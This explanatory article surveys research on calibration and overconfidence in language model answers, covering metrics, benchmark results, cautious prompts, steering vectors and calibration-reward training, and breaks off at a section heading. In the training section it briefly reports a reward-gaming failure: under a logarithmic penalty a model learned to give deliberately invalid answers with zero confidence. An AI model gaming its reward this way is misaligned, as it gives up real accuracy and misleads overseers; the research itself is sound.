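# Effects of prompting and output wrappers on calibration and overconfidence in language model answers

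## What calibration and overconfidence mean for model answers

A language model is well calibrated when the confidence its answers express matches the share of them that are correct. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A model is overconfident when the confidence it states or implies is higher than that share. Overconfidence matters because language models often write false statements as fluently and definitely as true ones, and a reader who cannot check an answer has little besides the wording to judge it by.

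Developers have tried two kinds of remedy. Stylistic interventions change how an answer sounds, through a cautious tone, a disclaimer, a persona or a hedge (a word or phrase such as "possibly" that signals uncertainty). Structural interventions change the steps by which the model reaches or rates its answer, for instance by making it list missing evidence first. Developers often apply either kind through a prompt wrapper, which puts fixed instructions around the user's question, or an output wrapper, which adds text to the finished answer or rewords it. Researchers disagree about how much cautious wording can achieve. Some think it changes only the surface of an answer, some find that it improves calibration, and others would change the task instead of the tone. Judging between these views requires knowing where confidence appears in an answer and what would count as improving it.

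### The forms in which an answer carries confidence

The first form of confidence comes from probabilities that the user never sees. Before writing each token (a word or a fragment of one), the model computes a probability for every token it could write next. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. Researchers also use the entropy of the first token, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability. These numbers describe how likely the wording is, not how likely the claim is to be true. For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, might split its probability between "Sydney" and "It is Sydney", two phrasings of the same wrong answer.

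The second form is verbalised confidence, which the model writes out, usually as a percentage, as in "Sydney, 90%". It is easy to obtain and needs no access to the model's internals. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that such a number is only more generated text, because the model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. A program also has to find the number in the answer before it can be scored, and *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of model reliability, treats failure at that stage as a problem separate from miscalibration.

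Hedges are vaguer than numerical probabilities. "Probably Sydney" could mean 60% or 85%, so anyone who wants to score it must first choose a number for "probably". Abstention, or declining to give a definite answer, implies that confidence fell below some threshold, but the reader does not learn what the threshold was. A plain assertion, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney", contains no marker of confidence, and readers tend to take it as certain.

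One answer can have several of these forms of confidence at once, and they can differ. For example, an answer can include a stated confidence of 95% even though the model assigned it a low token probability.

### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, write the ideal as a conditional probability. Let *C* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let *s* be its confidence. Perfect calibration then means that, for every level *p*,

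$$P(C = 1 \mid s = p) = p$$

No finite test covers every level, so researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N} \, \lvert \text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m \rvert$$

Here *N* is the number of answers and *n<sub>m</sub>* is the number in bin *m*. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) use ten equal bins and an eleventh for answers given with exactly 100% confidence, which separates claims of certainty from claims of high confidence. ECE doesn't show the direction of the error, so a model that is 20 points overconfident gets the same value as one that is 20 points underconfident. Michael and colleagues therefore also compute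 overconfidence as mean confidence minus accuracy.

Discrimination is a separate property. It concerns how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If *R* is the set of right answers and *W* the set of wrong ones,

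$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|R|\,|W|} \sum_{i \in R} \sum_{j \in W} \left( \mathbb{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{1}[s_i = s_j] \right)$$

Chance level is 0.5. The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (s_i - C_i)^2$$

A constructed example shows how much these measures can differ. A model answers ten questions, gets six right, and states 90% confidence in every answer. All ten answers fall into one bin, where confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.30, so ECE is 0.30. Every pair of a right and a wrong answer is tied in confidence, so AUROC is 0.5. The Brier score is (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.33.

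Suppose a developer then adds an instruction to be cautious, and the model gives every answer 60% confidence. ECE drops to zero, a perfect score, because six of the ten answers are correct. AUROC stays at 0.5 because a reader still can't tell which four are wrong.

Suppose instead that the caution is selective, with 80% confidence on the six right answers and 30% on the four wrong ones. Confidence is now 20 points too low on the right answers and 30 points too high on the wrong ones, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.24, not much better than at the start. But in all 24 pairings of a right answer with a wrong one, the right answer has the higher confidence.

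| Constructed example: ten answers, six correct | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Blanket caution: 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Selective caution: 80% on right answers, 30% on wrong ones | 0.24 | 1.0 | 0.06 |

Blanket caution has by far the best ECE, but it doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. A lower ECE does not by itself show that a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Lower average confidence doesn't show this either, since the mean is 60% in both cautious cases. If a developer withholds any answer with confidence below 50%, the six right answers are kept and the four wrong ones dropped under selective caution, while all ten are kept under blanket caution.

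The Brier score ranks the cases sensibly, and a little algebra shows why. When all answers in a bin share one confidence level,

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N} (\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m)^2 \; - \; \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N} (\text{acc}_m - \text{acc})^2 \; + \; \text{acc}(1 - \text{acc})$$

The first term penalises miscalibration, and the second rewards separating right answers from wrong ones. The last depends only on overall accuracy, which here makes it 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Blanket caution can only remove the first term, so the lowest score it can reach is 0.24 if the answers stay the same. Selective caution scores 0.06 − 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.06.

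A real model has shown something close to the selective case. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) trained Google's small Gemma 3 4B model to state a confidence that reflected how often it had answered a question correctly in ten tries. The trained model used almost only two values, 5% and 95%. Its answers at 95% were right 77.1% of the time and its answers at 5% were right 22.3% of the time, so both values were off by 17 or 18 points, but AUROC rose from 0.554 to 0.774. Cacioli treats the result as exploratory. The preregistered version of the training failed, and the successful version lowered accuracy by 7.5 points.

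The word "confidence" is ambiguous in one more way. Chatbots usually sample their text, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. If a model solves a question in six runs out of ten, the ideal confidence in a given answer is 1 or 0, depending on whether it is correct, while the ideal confidence in the model's ability to solve the question is 0.6. Yang and colleagues call these two targets response calibration and capability calibration. They prove that the expected Brier scores for the two differ by exactly the variance of correctness across runs, which is 0.24 for this question. They say earlier work has mostly measured response calibration. That is also the kind that matters to someone reading a single answer.

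### Where an intervention enters

Language models write tokens in sequence, so each token depends on the prompt and the tokens before it, but not on later ones. This limits what a wrapper can do at each point.

When a program appends a disclaimer, the answer already exists, and the disclaimer cannot change it. Accuracy stays exactly where it was. If the same disclaimer follows every answer, it cannot help anyone sort right from wrong either. It can at most lower the confidence that readers take from the text, for good and bad answers alike, which is the blanket caution of the example. (In a longer conversation the disclaimer becomes part of the text that precedes the next answer, and might influence that one.)

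A tone instruction placed before the question can influence the answer more broadly, because every token of the answer depends on it. "Be careful and admit uncertainty" may only insert a "perhaps" before "Sydney", or it may make the model more likely to answer "Canberra" or to abstain. Any of these outcomes is possible, so only experiments can show which of them a given instruction produces.

Requiring intermediate steps does more, because it gives the answer new text to depend on, and this text differs from question to question. A model that must first list several candidate cities may write "Canberra" before it chooses an answer. But a model can also fill a "missing evidence" field with the same stock sentence every time, in which case the step adds almost nothing.

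Order also matters for the rating, because a percentage can depend on the words of the answer only if it comes after them. Cacioli summarises work by Kumaran and colleagues, who found that a model computes its confidence automatically while it writes the answer, stores the result at positions next to the answer, and retrieves it when it writes the number. If this holds widely, then by the time a request for modest phrasing arrives after the answer, the model has already done much of the relevant computation.

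Stylistic and structural interventions differ by degree. "Sound less certain" is mostly stylistic, while "write down three alternatives and the evidence against each, then answer" is mostly structural. "Say so when you are unsure" is harder to classify. It reads like a request about tone, but a model can follow it usefully only if something in its processing rates the answer. Asking for a percentage looks like a formatting change but also adds a rating step. An output wrapper that sends the finished answer back through a model for softening can change the facts as well as the wording. In doubtful cases, a useful test is how much question-specific text or computation the intervention adds before the final answer or rating.

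Changing only how a model is asked to report its confidence can unexpectedly make its answers much less accurate. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) gave 524 trivia questions to seven small models (3 to 9 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions) under two prompts. One asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The other asked the model to classify its confidence into one of ten labelled classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without reasoning or explanation. Five of the seven models answered 59–76% of the questions correctly under the first prompt but only 0.2–4.2% under the second. The drop may be specific to that wording, and one model was still 65.2% accurate on the minority of its outputs that a program could read.

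### How overconfident models are by default

The percentage prompt in the same study gives a baseline for small models. On average, 91.7% of the readable answers carried a stated confidence of 95% or more, ranging from 72.4% to 96.8% across models. Two models gave no rating below 50% in more than 500 questions. AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, and what little discrimination there was came from the few answers below the ceiling. Cacioli calls this a failure of validity, which is more basic than miscalibration because rescaling cannot restore distinctions that the model never expressed. The study used one minimal prompt, one test set and greedy decoding (the model always picks its likeliest next token), and richer prompts might produce more informative ratings.

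Models' internal signals do seem to carry information about accuracy that stated confidence leaves out. In Gemma 3 4B before any extra training, 97.7% of stated confidences were at the top of the scale, and stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. On the same questions, the entropy of the first token reached an AUROC of 0.701, and a simple classifier that Cacioli trained on the model's internal activations reached up to 0.837. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models it studied encode well-calibrated information about their accuracy along one direction of their internal activity and their stated confidence along another, almost perpendicular direction (cosine similarity below 0.04).

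A model's stated confidence can be much less well calibrated than its token probabilities. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, among prompts that yielded readable confidence often enough to be included, stated confidence averaged 60–78 points above accuracy and 25–60 points above token-probability confidence on the same items. Gemma 3 4B, with an accuracy of 15.7%, had an ECE of 0.497 using token probabilities and 0.783 using stated confidence. Training probably contributes to this. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) raises the possibility that training a raw model to be an assistant strengthens a tendency towards high confidence.

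Larger models do better, though how much better depends on the difficulty of the questions. Michael and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six question sets and found an average stated confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. This nine-point gap is an average of errors in both directions. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test and on spotting false answers, but nearly all were underconfident on easy science questions and reading comprehension. Psychologists call the same pattern in people the hard–easy effect.

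LifeEval is a test designed to vary only the difficulty of its questions. Given a person's sex and current age, the model guesses their age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability comes from American life tables. With a one-year margin, the models gave an average probability of 34.2%, while the real figure was 9.6%. Expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.037 for the five models sold as reasoning models and 0.150 for the six chat models, and ranged from 0.025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.267 for Claude Haiku 3. Claude Haiku 3's stated confidence hardly changed with difficulty, so when a question became harder, its overconfidence grew by almost exactly the same amount.

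The longest public series of calibration results for more recent systems comes from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a leaderboard for 2,500 expert-level questions that Scale AI assembled with the Center for AI Safety. It reports root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them and so weighs large gaps more heavily than ECE does. When the benchmark appeared in 2025, errors above 80 accompanied accuracies below 10%. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found clearly lower errors in those two models than in their predecessors. By November 2026, the most accurate model on the leaderboard answered 54.8% of the questions correctly with an error of 39, and the second most accurate answered 46.5% with an error of 20, the lowest listed. An encyclopedia article, *Humanity's Last Exam*, reproduces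 Scale's figures of 1 May 2026 for named models, and a February edition of *Humanity's Last Exam* covers several more. The last column in the table below is calculated by addition.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 97 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 82 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 50 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 83 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 81 |
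| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7 | 83 | 89 |
| Nova Pro | 4.4 | 80 | 84 |

Adding a model's accuracy to its root-mean-square error gives an approximate upper limit on its average stated confidence, because the error cannot be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy. A model that stated 95% confidence after every answer would have an error of 90 at 5% accuracy and 49 at 46% accuracy, without having learned anything about its own mistakes. Much of the improvement over the years could likewise have come from rising accuracy alone. The limits in the table show no trend, and the leader's error of 39 is about what a constant 94% confidence would produce. The runner-up's error of 20 is harder to explain this way, since it limits that model's average confidence to about 67%.

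The benchmark probably makes models look worse than they would on everyday questions. Its makers accepted only questions that several frontier models had answered incorrectly or, for multiple choice, no better than chance. This selects for confident mistakes. The benchmark also contains errors. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) could confirm only 668 of the 2,500 items as released, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. A confident right answer counts as overconfidence when the answer key is wrong. On the corrected benchmark, eight models gained 7–10 points of accuracy on average, which would close about a fifth of a 45-point gap between confidence and accuracy if their confidence stayed the same.

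None of the leaderboard's figures measures discrimination, and the evidence on it for frontier models is thin and rather discouraging. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six of these models on the narrow task in its title. For five of the six, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was correct or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Average confidence differed widely and reliably between models, so a stated percentage was a better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was correct. Michael and colleagues did find a strong positive relation between confidence and accuracy on their broader tests. However, their plots pool several models, so some of that relation may come from differences between models, which would not help a user who has only one of them.

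## The case that cautious wording leaves calibration unchanged

A model told to sound less certain will write "perhaps" more often or lower its percentages. Skeptics of cautious prompts accept this, but they argue that calibration requires some way of telling which answers are likely to be wrong, which a request about tone does not supply. The model therefore lowers its confidence on right and wrong answers alike. This can still improve expected calibration error (ECE), as blanket caution did in the constructed example, but only if the amount of caution happens to suit the questions. Lowering 90% to 60% would worsen the calibration of a model that gets nine answers in ten right.

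If this view is correct, changing the tone should alter hedging and stated confidence but leave accuracy about the same. The new hedges should also appear in right answers about as often as in wrong answers.

### Experiments that changed only the tone

In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) ran paired experiments on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In one pair, they gave the model arithmetic and calendar problems with exact answers. They praised caution and welcomed hedging when in doubt in one prompt, and praised competence and asked for confident, concise answers in the other. They ran each prompt 24 times at a medium reasoning setting and 24 times at a high one.

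| Reasoning setting | Praise for | Accuracy | Share of answers with a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Caution | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| Medium | Competence | 0.625 | 0.042 |
| High | Caution | 0.792 | 0.167 |
| High | Competence | 0.667 | 0.042 |

At the medium setting, praise for caution raised the number of hedges from one to three and left accuracy unchanged, as sceptics would expect. At the high setting, accuracy was higher under praise for caution. Ahmed and colleagues also counted four wrong-but-confident errors (wrong answers with neither a hedge nor a refusal) under praise for caution and eight under praise for competence.

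The halving of confident errors is weak evidence that cautious wording works, because the hedges had little to do with it. The counts of four and eight fit only the high setting, where the model got five answers wrong under praise for caution and eight under praise for competence. Three of the four avoided errors were therefore answers that the model got right, and at most one was a wrong answer with a hedge. Under praise for caution, the model hedged one of its five wrong answers and three of its 19 right ones. If a hedge counts as lower confidence, this gives an AUROC of about 0.52, which is almost chance.

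The result counts against the sceptics on accuracy, which they did not expect a change of tone to improve. Hidden reasoning was about 546 characters longer when the prompt praised caution, so the prompt may have changed how the model worked as well as how its answers sounded.

However, 24 runs are too few to show much. The 95% interval is about 0.60 to 0.91 for the accuracy of 0.792, and 0.47 to 0.82 for the accuracy of 0.667. If the two kinds of praise made no difference, a gap as large as four against eight would still appear in about a third of such experiments, and an accuracy gap this large in about half. The hedging measure is also flawed, because a program searched for words such as "might" and "probably", yet the study records that every answer under praise for caution was a bare value. The hedges it counted were probably in the model's reasoning, which a user might never see.

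Other pairs in the study separated form from content. In code repair, exam-like wording raised the share of answers in the required format from 74% to 100% at the high setting, but the share with the required fixes was 42% under both wordings. When a prompt for references let the model admit uncertainty, about three quarters of its answers gave no reference. That may have been sensible for a model without a search tool, but nobody checked whether the references it gave were real, so the result doesn't show whether the model abstained when it should have.

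Personas are another test, because they can change a model's confidence without asking for a particular level. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, had Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o answer questions as an expert or a layperson, and as people of different races, genders and ages. The models' stated confidence followed stereotypes about these groups, while their accuracy stayed the same. If two personas differ in average confidence but not in accuracy, the model can be calibrated under at most one of them.

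### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

A mechanism proposed in 2026 would explain these results. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miranda Miao and Lyle Ungar studied models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three families. They report that information about accuracy and information about stated confidence lie along almost perpendicular directions inside a model.

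At each layer, a model represents its current position in the text as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A direction is a set of weights, one per activation, used to add the activations into a single score. To find the accuracy direction, Miao and Ungar had a model answer each question 50 times and recorded the share of correct answers. They fitted weights to predict this share from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. To find the confidence direction, they asked the model only to rate its chance of solving the problem and fitted weights to predict the rating. On new questions, the scores explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence.

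The cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights measures how closely they agree:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{w_{\text{acc}} \cdot w_{\text{conf}}}{\lVert w_{\text{acc}} \rVert \, \lVert w_{\text{conf}} \rVert}$$

A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they are opposite. In the raw version of Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between the confidence and accuracy directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer, so moving along the confidence direction would hardly change the accuracy score.

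Two fitted directions can be perpendicular even when the information they capture overlaps, since other weights might predict equally well. Miao and Ungar therefore removed the ten most predictive accuracy directions from the activations and tried to predict confidence from what remained. The prediction kept 96–99% of its explanatory power. In the reverse test, the prediction of accuracy kept 72–96%, so some overlap is possible.

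They then tested whether a confidence direction controls what the model writes. They asked for a rating under eleven versions of the prompt, most of which added a note about confidence. One note told the model to be very cautious and to "tend to give low confidence on almost all of the answers". For each question, they took the average activations from versions that produced ratings above 75% and subtracted the average from versions that produced ratings below 25%. Averaging these differences over questions gave a steering vector *v*. While the model wrote its rating, they added a multiple of this vector to the activations *h* at each token *t*:

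$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t + \alpha \hat{v}$$

Here *v̂* is the vector rescaled to the typical size of the activations, and *α* sets the strength and sign of the push. Stated confidence on mathematics problems moved over a wide range:

| Mean stated confidence (%) | *α* = −0.75 | No steering | *α* = +0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 23.1 | 64.7 | 99.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2 | 45.3 | 85.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.3 | 66.0 | 92.5 |

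Vectors built from math problems also shifted confidence on trivia and general knowledge, though only slightly in Qwen. Vectors from base models also worked on the versions trained as assistants.

These experiments come close to showing how a tone instruction acts inside a model. The vector came from cautious and confident notes, and adding it at one fixed strength raised or lowered average confidence, similar to the effect of blanket caution. To improve calibration, Miao and Ungar also had to use the accuracy score. For each question, they read the score, worked out what confidence it justified, and set the steering strength to produce that confidence. ECE on mathematics problems fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. SteerConf, which uses cautious and confident prompts, did worse than this method for all three models and worse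 than no intervention for Llama.

This evidence is limited. The steering vector's failure to separate easy questions from hard ones is partly built in, because Miao and Ungar derived it from differences within each question to cancel out the effect of difficulty. Their calibrated confidence is also an average over 50 generated ratings, which they compare with accuracy over 50 attempts. Yang and colleagues call this capability calibration, and it is less informative about whether any single answer is right. Larger models may also organise the information differently.

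Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, examined where hedges come from in Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. They used 450 puzzles about, for example, a pencil in one of three boxes. The pencil's place is certain if the story rules out two boxes, but if it rules out only one, the model should express uncertainty. The model could do so in words such as "might", by answering "I don't know", or with a score below 5 on a 1-to-5 scale. It always expressed certainty when it should have, but it also did so in 14% of the uncertain puzzles when answering in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when giving a score. The 80% may overstate the model's overconfidence, since a model could give a 5 because it is sure that the story doesn't settle the question.

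To find the cause, Mazzaccara and colleagues used transcoders, auxiliary networks that break a layer's computation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found that the model expresses certainty by default. Features active in both kinds of puzzle produced assertive words such as "is", while a small group of uncertainty features accounted for most of the model's tendency to say "might". When they suppressed the 20 strongest uncertainty features, correct expressions of uncertainty fell from 99% to zero. Suppressing the 20 strongest certainty features had no effect on answers that expressed certainty. On this account, the model is overconfident whenever the uncertainty features are too weak to override the default.

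Strengthening the same 20 features corrected 32 of 34 errors in words and 30 of 82 errors in abstention, but only one of 241 errors in scores. In those cases, the model already gave the score of 5 an average probability of 0.95, and the features could not shift it. A prompt that acts through these features could make a model's wording more careful without changing its scores.

The study only partly supports the sceptics. Mazzaccara and colleagues strengthened the features only in answers they knew to be wrong, so the counts don't measure how many justified assertions the same change would have turned into hedges. In a further test on everyday possibilities, strengthening the features had a larger effect for improbable events, such as eating soup from a bucket, than for probable ones, which suggests some selectivity. The puzzles also test whether a model notices that evidence is incomplete,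 which is different from noticing that its memory of a fact is unreliable. The study covered one model, with its reasoning mode switched off.

### Hedges and percentages that carry little information

A hedge could be useful even if a model used it unusually. If "fairly certain" always meant that 65% of the answers were right, a developer could convert the phrase into a number. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested whether hedges are this consistent, using seven models and seven question sets. They gave each hedge a value equal to the percentage of answers containing it that were right. For example, GPT-4o wrote "fairly certain" in 31 answers to one set of yes-or-no questions, and 20 of those answers were right, so the phrase's value was about 65%.

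ECE averaged 0.082 when Liu and colleagues applied these values to new questions from the same set, and 0.177 when they applied them to a different set. The ranking of hedges by accuracy also varied between question sets, with an average correlation of only 0.21, so a phrase that went with high accuracy on one set could go with low accuracy on another. More accurate models had more consistent rankings, but even GPT-4o's correlation was only 0.28.

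This study compared hedges with accuracy, but a model might still use hedges consistently to express its own degree of belief, even when that belief is mistaken. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 question sets. They estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers to the same question and counting how many did not contradict it. For each hedge, they averaged these estimates over all the sentences that contained it. The averages predicted internal confidence with an error of 0.08–0.16 on new questions from the same set and 0.12–0.29 on other sets.

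The ranking of hedges was much more stable here, with correlations of at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. But Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the markers. When they left it out, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Most of the models they examined this way seem to distinguish fairly reliably between hedging and not hedging, but their choice between "probably" and "possibly" means much less. Sceptics therefore can't dismiss hedges as meaningless, because their presence carries some information about internal confidence.

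Liu and Cohan also tried an instruction that told models they were good at sensing their own uncertainty and had access to internal signals of it. In all four models they tested, the hedges became harder to tell apart by internal confidence. The spread between hedges, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean, fell from 0.29 to 0.13 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.17 to 0.12 in Qwen3-32B. Earlier work had found that this kind of prompt made hedges match internal confidence better when people interpreted the words in the ordinary way. Both results can be true, because a model may choose words that better suit its usual level of confidence while distinguishing less between cases where it is more or less confident.

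*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods of estimating confidence on 11 models. One test changed only the instructions, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question", and compared confidence across prompts that had produced equivalent answers. The percentages that models stated as their confidence hardly changed. On a scale where 1 means no variation, they scored 0.98 on a set of questions about little-known facts and 0.99 on a set of science questions. The paper also cites earlier studies in which changes to the prompt did affect confidence estimates.

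They then sampled ten answers to each question and checked whether confidence differed more between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. A perfect judge of correctness scored 1 in their simulation. Stated confidence scored 0.03 on the science questions and 0.07 on the little-known facts. The answer's token probabilities scored 0.17 and 0.20. The probability the model assigned to "True" when asked whether the answer was true scored 0.18 and 0.25.

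A percentage that barely changes when the answer changes provides little information about that answer. Its stability under rewording doesn't count for much either, since a model that gave 95% every time would be perfectly stable. In the persona results, the percentage does change when the wording implies a different kind of speaker. These findings suggest that stated confidence depends more on the role the prompt sets up than on the answer it accompanies. The percentage may still be useful for distinguishing hard questions from easy ones. In the simulation, an estimate based only on each question's difficulty had an AUROC of 0.83.

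### Training as the remedy

If the problem is that a model's output does not use what the model encodes about its accuracy, sceptics would rather change the model than the prompt. Mehul Damani, Isha Puri and colleagues at MIT developed a prominent method for this, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), which they present in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025).

Reinforcement learning has a model attempt many problems and makes the behaviour that earned high rewards more likely. The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model expresses. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and admitting doubt earns nothing. RLCR has the model state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 and subtracts a penalty based on the Brier score. With *C* for correctness (1 or 0) as before, the reward is

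$$R = C - (q - C)^2$$

A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, while a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81. At 50% confidence, the rewards are 0.75 and −0.25. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward simplifies to

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true probability, so the model scores best by stating that probability. The first term grows with *p*, so better answers also raise the score.

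Like the Brier penalty, a logarithmic penalty rewards honest probabilities, but it has no upper limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this creates an incentive to give deliberately wrong answers with almost no confidence. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem, an honest attempt has an expected reward of about −0.31 under the logarithmic penalty, while an answer that is certainly wrong, given with zero confidence, has a reward of 0. *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports this failure on a toy task. The model trained with the logarithmic penalty almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, so its calibration was perfect but its accuracy was zero. With the Brier penalty, accuracy was 34.4% and ECE was 0.02.

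Training with RLCR reduced calibration error by up to 90% on ordinary benchmarks without lowering accuracy, according to the MIT EECS article *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*. The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters and also tested it on six datasets not used in training. Training with the usual reward worsened calibration. This supports the sceptics' view that overconfidence comes partly from what training rewards, which a line in a prompt does not change.

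However, training can also produce blanket caution. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) applied RLCR to Qwen3-8B and found that calibration error (ECE) fell but discrimination (AUROC) did not rise. They trace this to the model's confidence prior, the confidence values it uses before training. In the three models they examined, fewer than 5% of answers had a confidence below 50%, and even wrong answers mostly had high confidence.

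Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries. Let *π<sub>i</sub>* be the probability that the model states confidence value *i*, *u<sub>i</sub>* the expected calibration reward for stating it, and *J* the average reward over all values. Training adjusts the model's internal preference *η<sub>i</sub>* for that value in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i \,(u_i - J)$$

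If the model almost never outputs 30%, *π<sub>i</sub>* is close to zero and so is the adjustment, even on questions where 30% would be the best choice. Training then mainly moves probability among the few values the model already uses. This can lower average confidence without teaching the model which answers should have lower confidence. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

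Wang and colleagues add a stage before reinforcement learning, called CalibSFT, to widen the range of confidence values. The model attempts each question 50 times, and each attempt receives a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the attempt's own score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. For a question that the model solves 60% of the time, right answers get a target of 80% and wrong answers a target of 30%, the same values as the selective caution in the constructed example. The training set contains equal numbers of examples for each target value, so low confidence is no longer rare. The model learns its confidence from all attempts but its reasoning only from the correct ones, so it doesn't learn to imitate mistakes. Across 16 benchmarks and five reinforcement learning methods, the extra stage improved calibration and discrimination, with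 similar accuracy.

### Whether a better prompt could reach the signal

Defenders of prompting can use much of the same evidence. If a model encodes its likely accuracy before it starts writing, it already has the information that calibration requires. Steering improved calibration without changing the model's weights. Prompts also change activations, and the steering vectors came from prompts, so a suitable instruction might make the answer reflect that information.

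In Miao and Ungar's own measurements, the relationship between the confidence and accuracy directions depended on the prompt. They repeated the comparison with a simpler method, which subtracts average activations for low confidence or accuracy from those for high. When the prompt asked only for a confidence rating, the cosine between the two directions reached 0.26, a weak alignment. When it also asked the model to solve the problem after rating its confidence, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, so the directions partly opposed each other. Miao and Ungar call this reasoning contamination. But they read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the request alone changed the relationship.

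This is good evidence that prompts can affect how closely stated confidence follows accuracy, but weaker evidence that cautious wording does. The two prompts set different tasks, and neither asked for a careful tone. Results from asking "is this answer true?" have the same limitation. That question provided more information about the answer than a stated percentage did, but only when researchers read the token probabilities.

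The sceptics' evidence also has a gap. One of the eleven notes in the steering study explained that a confidence of 30 should mean being right about 30% of the time, and asked the model to be precise and honest. Miao and Ungar used the resulting ratings to build their vector but did not report how well calibrated those ratings were. The mechanism makes it plausible, but does not prove, that such a note shifts confidence in all answers together. A direct test would compare the same model with and without the note and check whether confidence falls further on wrong answers than on right ones.

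## The case that cautious instructions can improve calibration

Defenders of cautious instructions argue that a model can have information about its likely errors that it doesn't express, and that a suitable instruction can bring this information out. The best evidence would be a rise in AUROC, because lowering confidence on every answer can also reduce expected calibration error (ECE).

### Whether a prompt can move stated confidence

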